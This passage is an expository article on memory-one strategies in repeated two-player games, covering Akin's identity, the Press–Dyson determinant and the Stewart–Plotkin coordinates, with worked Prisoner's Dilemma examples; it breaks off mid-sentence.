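# A coordinate system for memory-one strategies in repeated two-player games

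## Repeated games and strategies that remember one round

In a repeated game, the same players play many times, with some memory of earlier rounds. Economists and evolutionary biologists use the simplest kind, with two players and two choices per round, to study reciprocity, meaning how two players can come to cooperate when each would gain in any single round by refusing. Strategies for such a game can be arbitrarily complex, but much of the theory concerns memory-one strategies, in which a player considers only the outcome of the last round. Four probabilities are enough to specify a memory-one strategy.

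Those probabilities are hard to interpret because they give little hint of the payoffs the two players will end up with. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Ethan Akin (2013) described the same strategies by four other numbers, built from the payoffs. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) adapted Akin's numbers to study which strategies withstand competition in an evolving population.

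### The game and its payoffs

In each round, two players, X and Y, simultaneously choose to cooperate (c) or defect (d). The four possible outcomes are cc, cd, dc and dd, where the first letter is X's move and the second is Y's. X's payoffs in these outcomes are, in order, R (reward), S (sucker's payoff), T (temptation) and P (punishment). The game is symmetric, so Y's payoffs in the same order are R, T, S and P.

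| (X's payoff, Y's payoff) | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | R, R | S, T |
| X defects | T, S | P, P |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R > P > S. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets P, which is less than the R they would get by both cooperating. The definition usually adds the condition 2R > T + S, because otherwise the players could match or beat steady cooperation by alternating between cd and dc, which gives each of them (S + T)/2 per round. Akin shows that, under this condition, the mean of the two players' long-run payoffs never exceeds R, and equals R only when cc has a long-run frequency of 1.

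Swapping the order of P and S gives the Snowdrift game, T > R > S > P. In the usual story, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. In a Stag Hunt, R > T > P > S. The best reply is always to do what the other player does, and a player who cooperates alone gets the lowest payoff.

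The donation game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma that recurs throughout this literature because its algebra is simple. Cooperating costs a player C and gives the other player B, with B > C > 0. So R = B − C, S = −C, T = B and P = 0, and both Prisoner's Dilemma conditions always hold. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, also consider a variant in which a lone cooperator recovers some fraction of the benefit B. When that fraction exceeds C/B, S rises above P and the game becomes a Snowdrift game.

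For numerical examples, most authors take R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Press and Dyson (2012) call these the conventional values in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, the paper that prompted Akin's work. Payoffs are utilities, so they already count everything a player cares about. Akin points out that if X would feel guilty at dc, then X's payoff there is lower than T, perhaps lower than R, and the game may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

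### Memory-one strategies

Repetition changes the problem because a player can answer a defection later. Suppose the game goes on for infinitely many rounds and each player cares only about the long-run average payoff per round, written s_X for X and s_Y for Y. A memory-one strategy for X is then a vector

p = (p_cc, p_cd, p_dc, p_dd),

where p_cd, for example, is the probability that X cooperates after a round in which X cooperated and Y defected. If every entry is 0 or 1 the strategy involves no randomness, and there are 2⁴ = 16 of those. Several have names.

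| Strategy | p | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Defects regardless |
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperates regardless |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copies the opponent's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, g, 1, g) | Does the same, but forgives a defection with probability g |
| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperates only after mutual cooperation |
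| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Keeps its move after R or T, switches after S or P |
| Repeat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | Repeats its own last move |

Tit-for-tat, the best known of these strategies, won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which submitted programs played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against each other. For generous tit-for-tat, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives g as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). In the donation game, both expressions equal 1 − C/B. With the conventional values they are 1/3 and 1/2, so g = 1/3.

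### From two strategies to two payoffs

Let Y also use a memory-one strategy, q, with its entries in Y's own order (Y's move first). An outcome that X records as cd is dc from Y's side, so after cd the relevant pair of probabilities is p_cd and q_dc. The full list of pairs is short:

| Last round | Chance that X cooperates next | Chance that Y cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| cc | p_cc | q_cc |
| cd | p_cd | q_dc |
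| dc | p_dc | q_cd |
| dd | p_dd | q_dd |

The players move independently, so the probability of each next outcome is the probability of X's move multiplied by the probability of Y's. After cd, for instance, both cooperate with probability p_cd q_dc, only X cooperates with probability p_cd (1 − q_dc), only Y cooperates with probability (1 − p_cd) q_dc, and both defect with probability (1 − p_cd)(1 − q_dc). The other three rows are calculated the same way.

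Together these sixteen chances define a Markov chain with four states, a random process in which the next state depends on the present one and on nothing earlier. Write M for the four-by-four table that holds them (a row for each last outcome, a column for each next one) and v = (v_cc, v_cd, v_dc, v_dd) for the long-run shares of rounds that end in each outcome. Over a long game, play must arrive at each outcome as often as it leaves, which in symbols is vM = v. A v that satisfies this, with entries summing to 1, is a stationary distribution of the chain. The payoffs follow by weighting:

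s_X = R v_cc + S v_cd + T v_dc + P v_dd
s_Y = R v_cc + T v_cd + S v_dc + P v_dd

A pairing that anyone can do by hand is an arbitrary p against always defect. Y never cooperates, so only cd and dd survive past the opening. From cd, play moves to dd with probability 1 − p_cd. From dd it moves to cd with probability p_dd. Traffic in the two directions has to balance, so v_cd (1 − p_cd) = v_dd p_dd, and since the two shares sum to 1,

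v_cd = p_dd / (1 − p_cd + p_dd).

McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games*, give payoff formulas that agree with this. With the conventional values, a generous tit-for-tat player (p_cd = p_dd = 1/3) is in cd a third of the time and earns 2/3, while the defector earns 7/3. A win-stay lose-shift player alternates between cooperating and defecting, so v_cd = 1/2, and it earns 1/2 while the defector earns 3. If X plays tit-for-tat, both players earn P = 1.

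Now try Repeat. Here p_cd = 1 and p_dd = 0, and the formula returns 0/0.

### When the opening move matters

A Repeat player who opened with cooperation keeps cooperating with the defector forever, and one who opened with defection keeps defecting, but v alone does not determine which of these happened. The chain has two absorbing sets, which are minimal sets of outcomes that play cannot leave once it enters them. If all eight probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, every outcome can follow every other, so the stationary distribution is unique. But all the named strategies have entries equal to 0 or 1, as do most of the strategies that matter.

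The standard example is tit-for-tat against itself. After cc both players cooperate again, and after dd both defect again. After cd each copies the other's last move, so the outcome alternates between dc and cd. So there are three absorbing sets, with average payoffs R, P and (S + T)/2. Press and Dyson call the scores indeterminate.

Akin makes the opening move part of the strategy, so two tit-for-tat players who both open with cooperation stay at cc and earn R each. Stewart and Plotkin leave opening moves out. They assume that players make errors, which keep every probability of cooperating between ε and 1 − ε. They compute the long-run payoffs with these errors and only then let ε shrink to zero. The errors make the stationary distribution unique, so the long-run payoffs don't depend on the opening moves.

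When two tit-for-tat players make errors very rarely, play stays at cc, at dd or in the alternation between cd and dc until one of them slips. A slip at cc or dd starts the alternation, and a slip during the alternation is equally likely to lead to cc or dd. Play therefore spends half its time in the alternation and a quarter each at cc and dd, so each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of all rounds. Each player earns (R + S + T + P)/4. With the conventional values this is 2.25, compared with 3 under Akin's rule. In the donation game it is R/2.

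Errors also separate nearly identical strategies. Grim and win-stay lose-shift differ only in p_dd. Without errors, two Grim players who open with cooperation earn R, and so do two win-stay lose-shift players. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) observe in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that when errors are rare but possible, the Grim pair falls into lasting defection after the first mistake. In the win-stay lose-shift pair, a mistake produces cd or dc, both players defect in the next round, and both cooperate in the round after that. As ε tends to 0, the Grim players' payoff tends to P and the win-stay lose-shift players' payoff tends to R.

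### Opponents who remember more

So far both players have looked back one round. Press and Dyson proved that if X's strategy is memory-one, any pair of long-run payoffs that Y can bring about with a longer memory is also achievable with some memory-one strategy for Y.

The proof constructs the substitute by averaging Y's probability of cooperating in the next round, separately for each of the four outcomes, over the whole long game. These four averages make up a memory-one strategy. X responds only to the previous outcome, and the chance of each next outcome is X's probability multiplied by Y's, so it is linear in Y's probability. After cc, for example, the average chance of each next outcome is therefore the same as if Y had used the averaged probability every time. The shares of cc, cd, dc and dd in the original game satisfy vM = v for the substitute, and the payoffs are the same.

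A player Y who repeats a cycle of three cooperations and one defection against tit-for-tat has to count, which a memory-one player cannot do. Once play has settled, the outcomes repeat in the order dc, cc, cc, cd. Y always cooperates after dc and cd, and cooperates half the time after cc. A memory-one Y can match these frequencies by tossing a coin after cc and cooperating otherwise. The order of outcomes becomes irregular, but cc still fills half of all rounds and cd and dc a quarter each, so both players still earn an average of 2.75 per round.

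(A long-memory Y can also behave so erratically that the average payoffs never settle. Akin handles this by considering every value to which the averages keep returning.)

The result holds for one fixed memory-one player X and one opponent Y, but longer memory can still help in other settings. The memory-one substitute for Y's strategy depends on X's strategy as well as Y's, so a Y who faces two different opponents may need two different substitutes. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) tested this on 152 pairs of memory-one opponents. Its longer-memory player, using one strategy against both opponents in a pair, never did worse than the best memory-one strategy and often did better. Stewart and Plotkin note that in an evolving population, Y also meets copies of Y, and what two long-memory players earn from each other can depend on how much they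 remember.

For that case, the search can sometimes be narrowed further. McAvoy and Nowak show that when X's four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, the payoff pairs Y can reach form a polygon, possibly a flattened one. Playing X against a list of 11 deterministic strategies is enough to find this polygon.

### Equilibrium, and what the four probabilities hide

A strategy is a symmetric Nash equilibrium if a player who faces it can do no better than to use it too. Write s(q, p) for the long-run payoff of a player using q against an opponent using p. Then p is an equilibrium when

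s(q, p) ≤ s(p, p) for every strategy q.

Always defect qualifies in any Prisoner's Dilemma, since its opponent gets S or P in each round and so never averages more than P. (Evolutionary robustness, the corresponding idea for finite populations, asks whether selection would favour a mutant's takeover.)

Whether tit-for-tat is an equilibrium depends on the convention about absorbing sets. After Y exploits a tit-for-tat player X once, X keeps defecting through the next round in which Y cooperates, and Y can exploit X again only after that round. The cd and dc rounds therefore alternate, so their long-run shares are equal, and so are the two players' payoffs. Equal payoffs cannot exceed R, which tit-for-tat earns against itself under Akin's rule with cooperative openings, so it is an equilibrium under that convention. Under vanishing errors, tit-for-tat earns only the average of the four payoffs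 against itself, while always cooperate earns R against it. A player would gain by switching to always cooperate, so tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium.

The definition covers every possible q, and *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) notes that this means uncountably many comparisons. The result on memory reduces these to comparisons with memory-one opponents, but such opponents still form a four-dimensional space, and the payoff in each pairing is a ratio of two determinants in eight probabilities. Inspecting p itself does not help much. For example, suppose p is (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) with the conventional payoffs. Against always defect, the formula above gives v_cd = 1/4, so the defector earns 5/4 + 3/4 = 2. Against always cooperate, play divides its time between cc and dc in the ratio two to one, so the cooperator also earns 2 × 3/3 = 2. The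 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this strategy as one that holds every opponent to exactly 2. If the third entry is lowered from 1/2 to 1/4, the strategy no longer does this, because a constant defector still earns 2 but a constant cooperator earns 1.5.

In Stewart and Plotkin's version of Akin's coordinates, the number 2 is one of the four numbers that specify the strategy. A reader couldn't tell from those four fractions that 2 is involved, or that changing one of them would destroy the property it describes.

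## The identity that holds against every opponent

The payoff formulas of the last section need the probabilities of both players. Akin's coordinates rest on an equation that needs only X's. To state it, subtract (1, 1, 0, 0) from X's strategy:

p̃ = (p_cc − 1, p_cd − 1, p_dc, p_dd).

This is the Press–Dyson vector. The subtracted vector has a 1 for each outcome in which X cooperated and a 0 for each in which X defected, so p̃ lists how much X's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next, outcome by outcome. The first two entries are never positive and the last two are never negative. Akin's identity is

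v · p̃ = 0,

where the dot means that corresponding entries are multiplied and the four products added. It holds whatever Y does.

### The proof

Let v_n be the four chances that round n ends in cc, cd, dc or dd, and let c_n be the chance that X cooperates in round n. X cooperates in round n exactly when the outcome is cc or cd, so c_n = v_n · (1, 1, 0, 0). In the next round X cooperates with probability p_cc if round n ended in cc, with probability p_cd if it ended in cd, and so on, so c_{n+1} = v_n · p. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

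c_{n+1} − c_n = v_n · p̃.

Now add these equations up over the first N rounds. On the left, every term except the first and last cancels (mathematicians say that the sum telescopes), which leaves

c_{N+1} − c_1 = v_1 · p̃ + v_2 · p̃ + … + v_N · p̃.

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the total on the right stays between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts. The average of the terms v_n · p̃ over N rounds is this total divided by N, so it is at most 1/N in absolute value. After a thousand rounds, it is within 0.001 of zero. If the average of the v_n tends to v, then v · p̃ = 0.

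In this argument, Y's behaviour affects only the v_n. Even if Y remembers the whole game or changes tactics every round, X still cooperates with probability p_cd after cd. The argument doesn't use the payoffs, so the identity holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt.

Moving the negative terms to the other side makes the meaning plainer:

(1 − p_cc) v_cc + (1 − p_cd) v_cd = p_dc v_dc + p_dd v_dd.

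The left side is how often X switches from cooperating to defecting, and the right side is how often X switches back. These rates have to match, because X cannot stop cooperating twice without starting again in between. Equivalently, as Glynatsi and colleagues explain, v · p and v · (1, 1, 0, 0) both give X's average rate of cooperation, the first from what X is about to do and the second from what X has just done. When Y never cooperates, the identity reduces to v_cd (1 − p_cd) = v_dd p_dd, the balance that the last section used against always defect.

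### What the identity implies for particular strategies

For a deterministic strategy, the entries of p̃ are all 0, 1 or −1, and the identity becomes very short. Ueda (2020) lists such equations in *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies*. Six of them follow directly from the definition.

| X's strategy | p̃ | Consequence against any opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (0, 0, 1, 1) | v_dc = v_dd = 0 |
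| Always defect | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | v_cc = v_cd = 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | (0, −1, 1, 0) | v_cd = v_dc |
| Grim | (0, −1, 0, 0) | v_cd = 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (0, −1, 0, 1) | v_cd = v_dd |
| Repeat | (0, 0, 0, 0) | None |

The first two rows are obvious without any theory. The tit-for-tat row is more useful, because the difference between the players' payoffs depends only on the uneven rounds:

s_Y − s_X = (T − S)(v_cd − v_dc).

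This gives, in one line, the last section's result that tit-for-tat and its opponent receive equal payoffs. Akin extends the result to mixtures of tit-for-tat and Repeat. If X follows tit-for-tat with probability a in each round and Repeat otherwise, then p = (1, 1 − a, a, 0) and p̃ = a(0, −1, 1, 0). For any a above 0, the factor a drops out of the identity, as it would for any other strategy mixed with Repeat, and again v_cd = v_dc. With a = 0.01, X takes a hundred rounds on average to respond to a run of defections, and Y collects T in each round until then. But X is just as slow to forgive, so Y eventually loses this advantage or settles into mutual defection, where a one-off gain has no effect on the long-run average.

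Grim never returns to cooperation after it has defected, so a cd round can happen at most once. Mixing in some Repeat delays the first retaliation, but it still comes with probability 1 if Y keeps defecting against a cooperating X, and v_cd is still 0. Y's payoff is then R v_cc + S v_dc + P v_dd, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma is below R unless v_cc = 1. X's payoff has T in place of S, so it is never lower than Y's. Ueda offers this as an explanation of why no opponent can beat Grim. X can do far better than Y. In one of Akin's examples, Y plays (0, 1, 1, 1), defecting only after mutual cooperation. Y's first defection against Grim makes X defect forever, while Y returns to cooperating and never defects again, so X earns T and Y earns S in every round from then on.

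### The determinant formula

Press and Dyson found the vector p̃ differently, starting with the assumption that Y is memory-one. Play then follows the table M of the last section, with vM = v. Subtracting 1 from each diagonal entry of M gives a table M′ with vM′ = 0. Dropping the last column of M′ and leaving out one row at a time gives four three-by-three tables. When v is unique, the determinants of these tables are v_cc, v_cd, v_dc and v_dd, up to signs and a common factor.

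Multiplying these four determinants by the entries of some vector f and adding them, with the right signs, is how one expands a four-by-four determinant along its last column. So v · f is proportional to the determinant of M′ with f in place of its last column. Adding one column to another leaves a determinant unchanged, and Press and Dyson add the first column to the second and to the third. Stewart and Plotkin write out the result, D(p, q, f), in full:

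| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | p_cc q_cc − 1 | p_cc − 1 | q_cc − 1 | f_cc |
| cd | p_cd q_dc | p_cd − 1 | q_dc | f_cd |
| dc | p_dc q_cd | p_dc | q_cd − 1 | f_dc |
| dd | p_dd q_dd | p_dd | q_dd | f_dd |

Dividing by the same determinant with f = (1, 1, 1, 1) removes the common factor:

v · f = D(p, q, f) / D(p, q, 1).

Column 2 is p̃, which does not contain Y's probabilities. The first two columns of M hold the probabilities that the next outcome is cc and cd, respectively, so their sum is the probability that X cooperates. In the cd row, for example, p_cd q_dc + p_cd (1 − q_dc) = p_cd. If f = p̃, columns 2 and 4 are identical, so the determinant is zero and v · p̃ = 0.

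The formula also gives the payoffs for a specific pair of players. If X plays generous tit-for-tat, (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3), and Y always defects, column 1 is (−1, 0, 0, 0) and the determinant reduces to −(f_cd + 2f_dd)/3. Dividing by its value at f = (1, 1, 1, 1), which is −1, gives v · f = (f_cd + 2f_dd)/3. With the conventional payoffs, X gets 2/3 and Y gets 7/3, as in the last section.

Proving the identity alone does not require the determinant. Since vM′ = 0, the product of v with each column of M′ is zero, so its product with p̃, the sum of the first two columns, is also zero.

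Both of these arguments assume that Y has fixed memory-one probabilities. Press and Dyson cover other opponents separately, using the memory-one substitute described earlier and a similar averaging argument for a Y who changes probabilities at every move. The determinant formula also fails when there are several absorbing sets, as with two tit-for-tat players, because all the three-by-three determinants are zero and the ratio is 0/0. The telescoping proof handles all these cases at once. It doesn't determine which absorbing set two tit-for-tat players end up in, but v_cd = v_dc holds in all three.

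### Who proved it

Akin credits the result and its "remarkably simple" proof to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. But Glynatsi and colleagues, who include Hilbe and Nowak, write that Akin was the first to describe the result.

An appendix by Hilbe and colleagues contains the telescoping sum, which they offer as a more elementary alternative to Press and Dyson's determinants. The appendix covers only zero-determinant strategies, those for which p̃ is a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs and a constant. It substitutes this weighted sum for p̃ at the start and so ends with an equation between payoffs. Akin leaves p̃ as it is, so the same few lines work for every memory-one strategy. Hilbe and colleagues say that they follow *Equal pay for all prisoners*, a 1997 paper by Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund on strategies that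 fix the opponent's payoff.

The name "Akin's Lemma" comes from a 2014 paper by Hilbe and others, according to *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015), which proves a version for games with discounting. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026) still uses the name in its "Multi-action Akin" lemma, and *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) uses a version of the lemma for games whose payoffs change between rounds.

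### Play that never settles down

The last step of the proof assumed that the average of the v_n tends to some v, but it may not. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives an example in which X plays tit-for-tat and Y alternates between ever longer blocks of cooperation and defection. Y cooperates in rounds 2 and 3, defects in rounds 4 to 9, cooperates in rounds 10 to 27, defects in rounds 28 to 81, and so on, with each block ending at a power of 3. Every block is twice as long as all the play before it, so Y's overall rate of cooperation rises towards 3/4 in each cooperative block and falls towards 1/4 in each block of defection. With the conventional values, both players' average payoffs swing between about 2.5 and 1.5 forever, so s_X and s_Y do not exist and no equation can relate them.

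In Ueda's version of the identity, the telescoping sum v_1 · p̃ + … + v_N · p̃ lies between −1 and 1 for every N, so the average of the terms v_n · p̃ tends to zero even if the average of the v_n does not converge. In the example, X and Y make different moves only around the switches between blocks, and those rounds alternate between cd and dc, so their total payoffs never differ by more than T − S, or 5 points with the conventional values, however many rounds they play.

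This is stronger than a statement about averages, because a total can grow without limit while the average still goes to zero. Ueda gives the example of the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), which holds Y's average payoff at 2 and keeps Y's expected total after N rounds within 3 points of 2N. In a simulation averaged over a million games, where the players began with mutual cooperation and Y then moved at random, Y's total stayed within this bound. The telescoping sum also shows that Y's expected lead over 2N in that experiment approaches 12/7, or about 1.7 points.

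Ueda writes that earlier work, including Akin's, assumed that the averages converge. Ueda's 2020 proof does state this assumption, but Akin had already proved in 2013 that the average of v_n · p̃ tends to zero against any opponent, and that proof includes the bound of 1. For the two-player game, the new paper mostly draws attention to an existing result. It adds explicit limits on total payoffs and extends the result to any finite number of players and actions.

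### Frequencies that no opponent can produce

Every opponent produces frequencies that satisfy the identity, but some frequencies that satisfy it are beyond any opponent's reach. Let X toss a fair coin in every round, so p = (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and p̃ = (−1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The identity then says only that X cooperates half the time:

v_cc + v_cd = v_dc + v_dd = 1/2.

The frequencies (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) pass this test. To produce them, Y would have to defect whenever X's coin comes up "cooperate" and cooperate whenever it comes up "defect". The players move simultaneously and the coin has no memory, so Y cannot know which is coming. If Y cooperates in a share y of all rounds, half of those rounds end in cc and half in dc, whatever pattern Y follows. The reachable frequencies are therefore

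v = (y/2, (1 − y)/2, y/2, (1 − y)/2),

with y anywhere from 0 to 1. These form a line segment, whereas the frequencies that satisfy the identity fill a whole rectangle.

With the conventional payoff values, X earns 0.5 + 3.5y and Y earns 3 − 1.5y. These are equal only at y = 1/2, where each player earns 2.25 rather than the 2.5 that (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) would give.

The identity is weaker than vM = v, which is a set of four equations, one for each outcome, that all contain Y's probabilities. Adding the equations for cc and cd cancels Y's probabilities and gives the identity. Frequencies are reachable only if some four probabilities for Y, all between 0 and 1, satisfy each of the four equations. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) maps the reachable set for particular choices of p by trying many opponents and plotting v_cd against v_dc.

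Any upper limit on Y's payoff that follows from the identity holds against every opponent, because every reachable v satisfies the identity. To show that Y can exceed some payoff, one has to name an opponent who produces the required frequencies, because frequencies that satisfy the identity may not be reachable. When Akin shows that a strategy with p_cc = 1 and p_cd < 1 fails to hold Y to R, he uses one of two opponents, always defect or (0, 1, 1, 1).

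## Four coordinates that describe every memory-one strategy

Akin's identity restricts how often the four outcomes occur, but players care about payoffs. The strategy (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which holds every opponent to exactly 2 with the conventional values, shows how to get from one to the other. Its Press–Dyson vector is

p̃ = (−1/4, −3/4, 1/2, 1/4) = −1/4 × (1, 3, −2, −1).

The vector (1, 3, −2, −1) is Y's list of payoffs, (3, 5, 0, 1), with 2 subtracted from each entry. Its dot product with v is therefore s_Y − 2, which is zero by the identity.

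Expressing p̃ usually takes more than a combination of Y's payoffs and a constant. Akin showed that adding two vectors, X's payoffs and a marker for uneven rounds, is enough to describe every memory-one strategy.

### The four vectors

| Vector | cc | cd | dc | dd | Product with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_X | R | S | T | P | s_X |
| S_Y | R | T | S | P | s_Y |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
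| L | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | v_cd + v_dc |

These vectors form a basis if every list of four numbers is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The test is whether the determinant of the table is nonzero. Akin calculates it as

−2(R − P)(T − S).

The determinant is zero if T = S or R = P, because the four vectors then fail to distinguish two of the outcomes. Among S_X − S_Y, S_X + S_Y, **1** and L, only the difference S_X − S_Y = (0, S − T, T − S, 0) has different entries for cd and dc, and it vanishes if T = S. Only the sum S_X + S_Y = (2R, S + T, S + T, 2P) can have different entries for cc and dd, and these are equal if R = P. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt, R > P and T > S, so the determinant is never zero.

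With the conventional payoffs, (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, could replace L as the fourth basis vector, and the equation would then contain v_cc instead of v_cd + v_dc. But L stays the same when the players swap roles, and its weight doesn't affect p_cc or p_dd because L is zero at cc and dd.

### The general payoff equation

Since the vectors form a basis, any strategy has unique weights α, β, γ and δ such that

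p̃ = α S_X + β S_Y + γ **1** + δ L.

Now take the product of both sides with v. The left side is zero by Akin's identity, and the last column of the table gives the right side:

α s_X + β s_Y + γ + δ(v_cd + v_dc) = 0.

Like the identity, this holds against every opponent. It is also equally informative, because the two payoffs and the share of uneven rounds determine v. The difference s_Y − s_X gives v_cd − v_dc, and combining this with the share of uneven rounds gives v_cd and v_dc separately. The sum of the payoffs then determines how the remaining rounds divide between cc and dd.

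To find the weights, compare the two sides entry by entry. The cc and dd entries are

p_cc − 1 = (α + β)R + γ and p_dd = (α + β)P + γ,

and subtracting one from the other leaves α + β. The cd and dc entries give α − β in the same way. It helps to define

h = (1 − p_cc + p_dd)/(R − P) and k = (1 − p_cd + p_dc)/(T − S).

The numerator of h adds up X's chances of changing its move after cc and after dd. The numerator of k does this for cd and dc. Then

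| Weight | Formula |
|---|---|
| α | (k − h)/2 |
| β | −(k + h)/2 |
| γ | [R p_dd + P(1 − p_cc)]/(R − P) |
| δ | [p_cd + p_dc − 1 + (S + T)h]/2 − γ |

Take generous tit-for-tat, (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3), with R, S, T, P = 3, 0, 5, 1. Here h = (1/3)/2 = 1/6 and k = (5/3)/5 = 1/3, so α = 1/12 and β = −1/4. Next, γ = (3 × 1/3)/2 = 1/2, and δ = (1/3 + 5/6)/2 − 1/2 = 1/12. The payoff equation is

s_X/12 − s_Y/4 + 1/2 + (v_cd + v_dc)/12 = 0.

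Against always defect, s_X = 2/3, s_Y = 7/3 and v_cd = 1/3, and there are no dc rounds. The four terms are 2/36, −21/36, 18/36 and 1/36, which add up to zero.

### Stewart and Plotkin's version

Multiplying all four weights by the same number doesn't change the equation, so only their ratios matter to the payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin divide by β, which makes the coefficient of s_Y equal to 1:

s_Y − χ s_X − (1 − χ)κ + λ(v_cd + v_dc) = 0.

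The fourth parameter, φ, keeps the scale that the division removed.

| From Akin's weights | From Stewart and Plotkin's parameters |
|---|---|
| φ = −β | β = −φ |
| χ = −α/β | α = φχ |
| κ = −γ/(α + β) | γ = φ(1 − χ)κ |
| λ = δ/β | δ = −φλ |

For generous tit-for-tat, φ = 1/4, χ = 1/3, κ = 3 and λ = −1/3. Against always defect, the left side of the new equation is 7/3 − 2/9 − 2 − 1/9, which is again zero.

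Substituting the right-hand column into the expansion of p̃ gives the four probabilities:

| Probability | In terms of φ, χ, κ and λ |
|---|---|
| p_cc | 1 − φ(1 − χ)(R − κ) |
| p_cd | 1 − φ[T − χS − (1 − χ)κ + λ] |
| p_dc | φ[χT − S + (1 − χ)κ − λ] |
| p_dd | φ(1 − χ)(κ − P) |

*Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) describes in words a more general version of these formulas, for games with any number of players. In the two-player case, X starts from a tendency to repeat its own last move. X becomes more likely to cooperate in proportion to its own last payoff (if χ is positive) and less likely in proportion to Y's. A constant sets the baseline. After a round in which the players made different moves, the chance that X cooperates drops by φλ, or rises if λ is negative, as in generous tit-for-tat.

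Readers who compare the original papers will meet several changes of notation:

- In the preprint of *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin give a vector formula and then a list of the four probabilities, with opposite signs. The list agrees with the table above and with a positive φ. Under the vector formula, generous tit-for-tat would have φ = −1/4. The payoff equation is the same either way.
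- Their 2013 paper makes Y the focal player, so s_X and s_Y trade places, and so do the labels cd and dc.
- The same paper introduces λ as a replacement for Akin's δ, but the two differ in sign as well as scale.
- Press and Dyson's χ is the inverse of the χ used here. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (2022) keeps their convention, so equalizers, which have χ = 0 here, appear there as a limit in which χ goes to infinity.
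- Akin uses the letter κ for one class of strategies, but for the slope that Stewart and Plotkin call χ.
- In *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, χ stands for the product φχ.

### The named strategies in the new coordinates

With the conventional payoffs, the formulas give the following values.

| Strategy | p | φ | χ | κ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 7/20 | −3/7 | 3 | −5/7 |
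| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 7/20 | −3/7 | 1 | −5/7 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 7/20 | −3/7 | 3 | 15/7 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 | −1/3 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1/5 | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/10 | 1 | undefined | 5 |
| Holds Y to 2 | (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Always cooperate and always defect differ only in κ. Moving from the first to the second subtracts 1 from all four probabilities, which is a step along the vector **1**. Win-stay lose-shift is always cooperate minus L, so it differs from always cooperate only in λ.

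The last row shows κ = 2, which was not apparent from the probabilities. Lowering p_dc from 1/2 to 1/4 leaves κ at 2 and gives φ = 9/40, χ = −1/9 and λ = 5/9. The equation now includes s_X and the uneven rounds, so Y's payoff can vary.

Strategies with λ = 0 are the zero-determinant strategies. Setting δ = 0 in the formula for the weights turns this into a condition on the probabilities. With the conventional payoffs it is

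3p_cc + p_dd = 1 + 2p_cd + 2p_dc.

In the donation game it is just p_cc + p_dd = p_cd + p_dc. Tit-for-tat satisfies both. Generous tit-for-tat (with g as defined earlier) satisfies the donation-game condition but not the other, because for any strategy of the form (1, g, 1, g),

δ = g(S + T − R − P)/(2(R − P)).

In the donation game, S + T = R + P, so δ is zero, but with the conventional values S + T exceeds R + P by 1. The value of χ changes too. Stewart and Plotkin place generous tit-for-tat at χ = 0 in the donation game, whereas here it is at χ = 1/3.

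The coordinates therefore depend on both the strategy and the game. Adding a constant to all payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number leaves χ unchanged and transforms κ in the same way as a payoff. The scale φ and the weight λ adjust to the new units, and the four probabilities stay the same.

The units themselves can be a problem. Akin (2015), in *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, objects that if payoffs are utilities, a unit of X's payoff has no fixed exchange rate with a unit of Y's. He therefore gives each player separate values R_1, S_1, T_1, P_1 and R_2, S_2, T_2, P_2. The construction survives this change, since the determinant becomes

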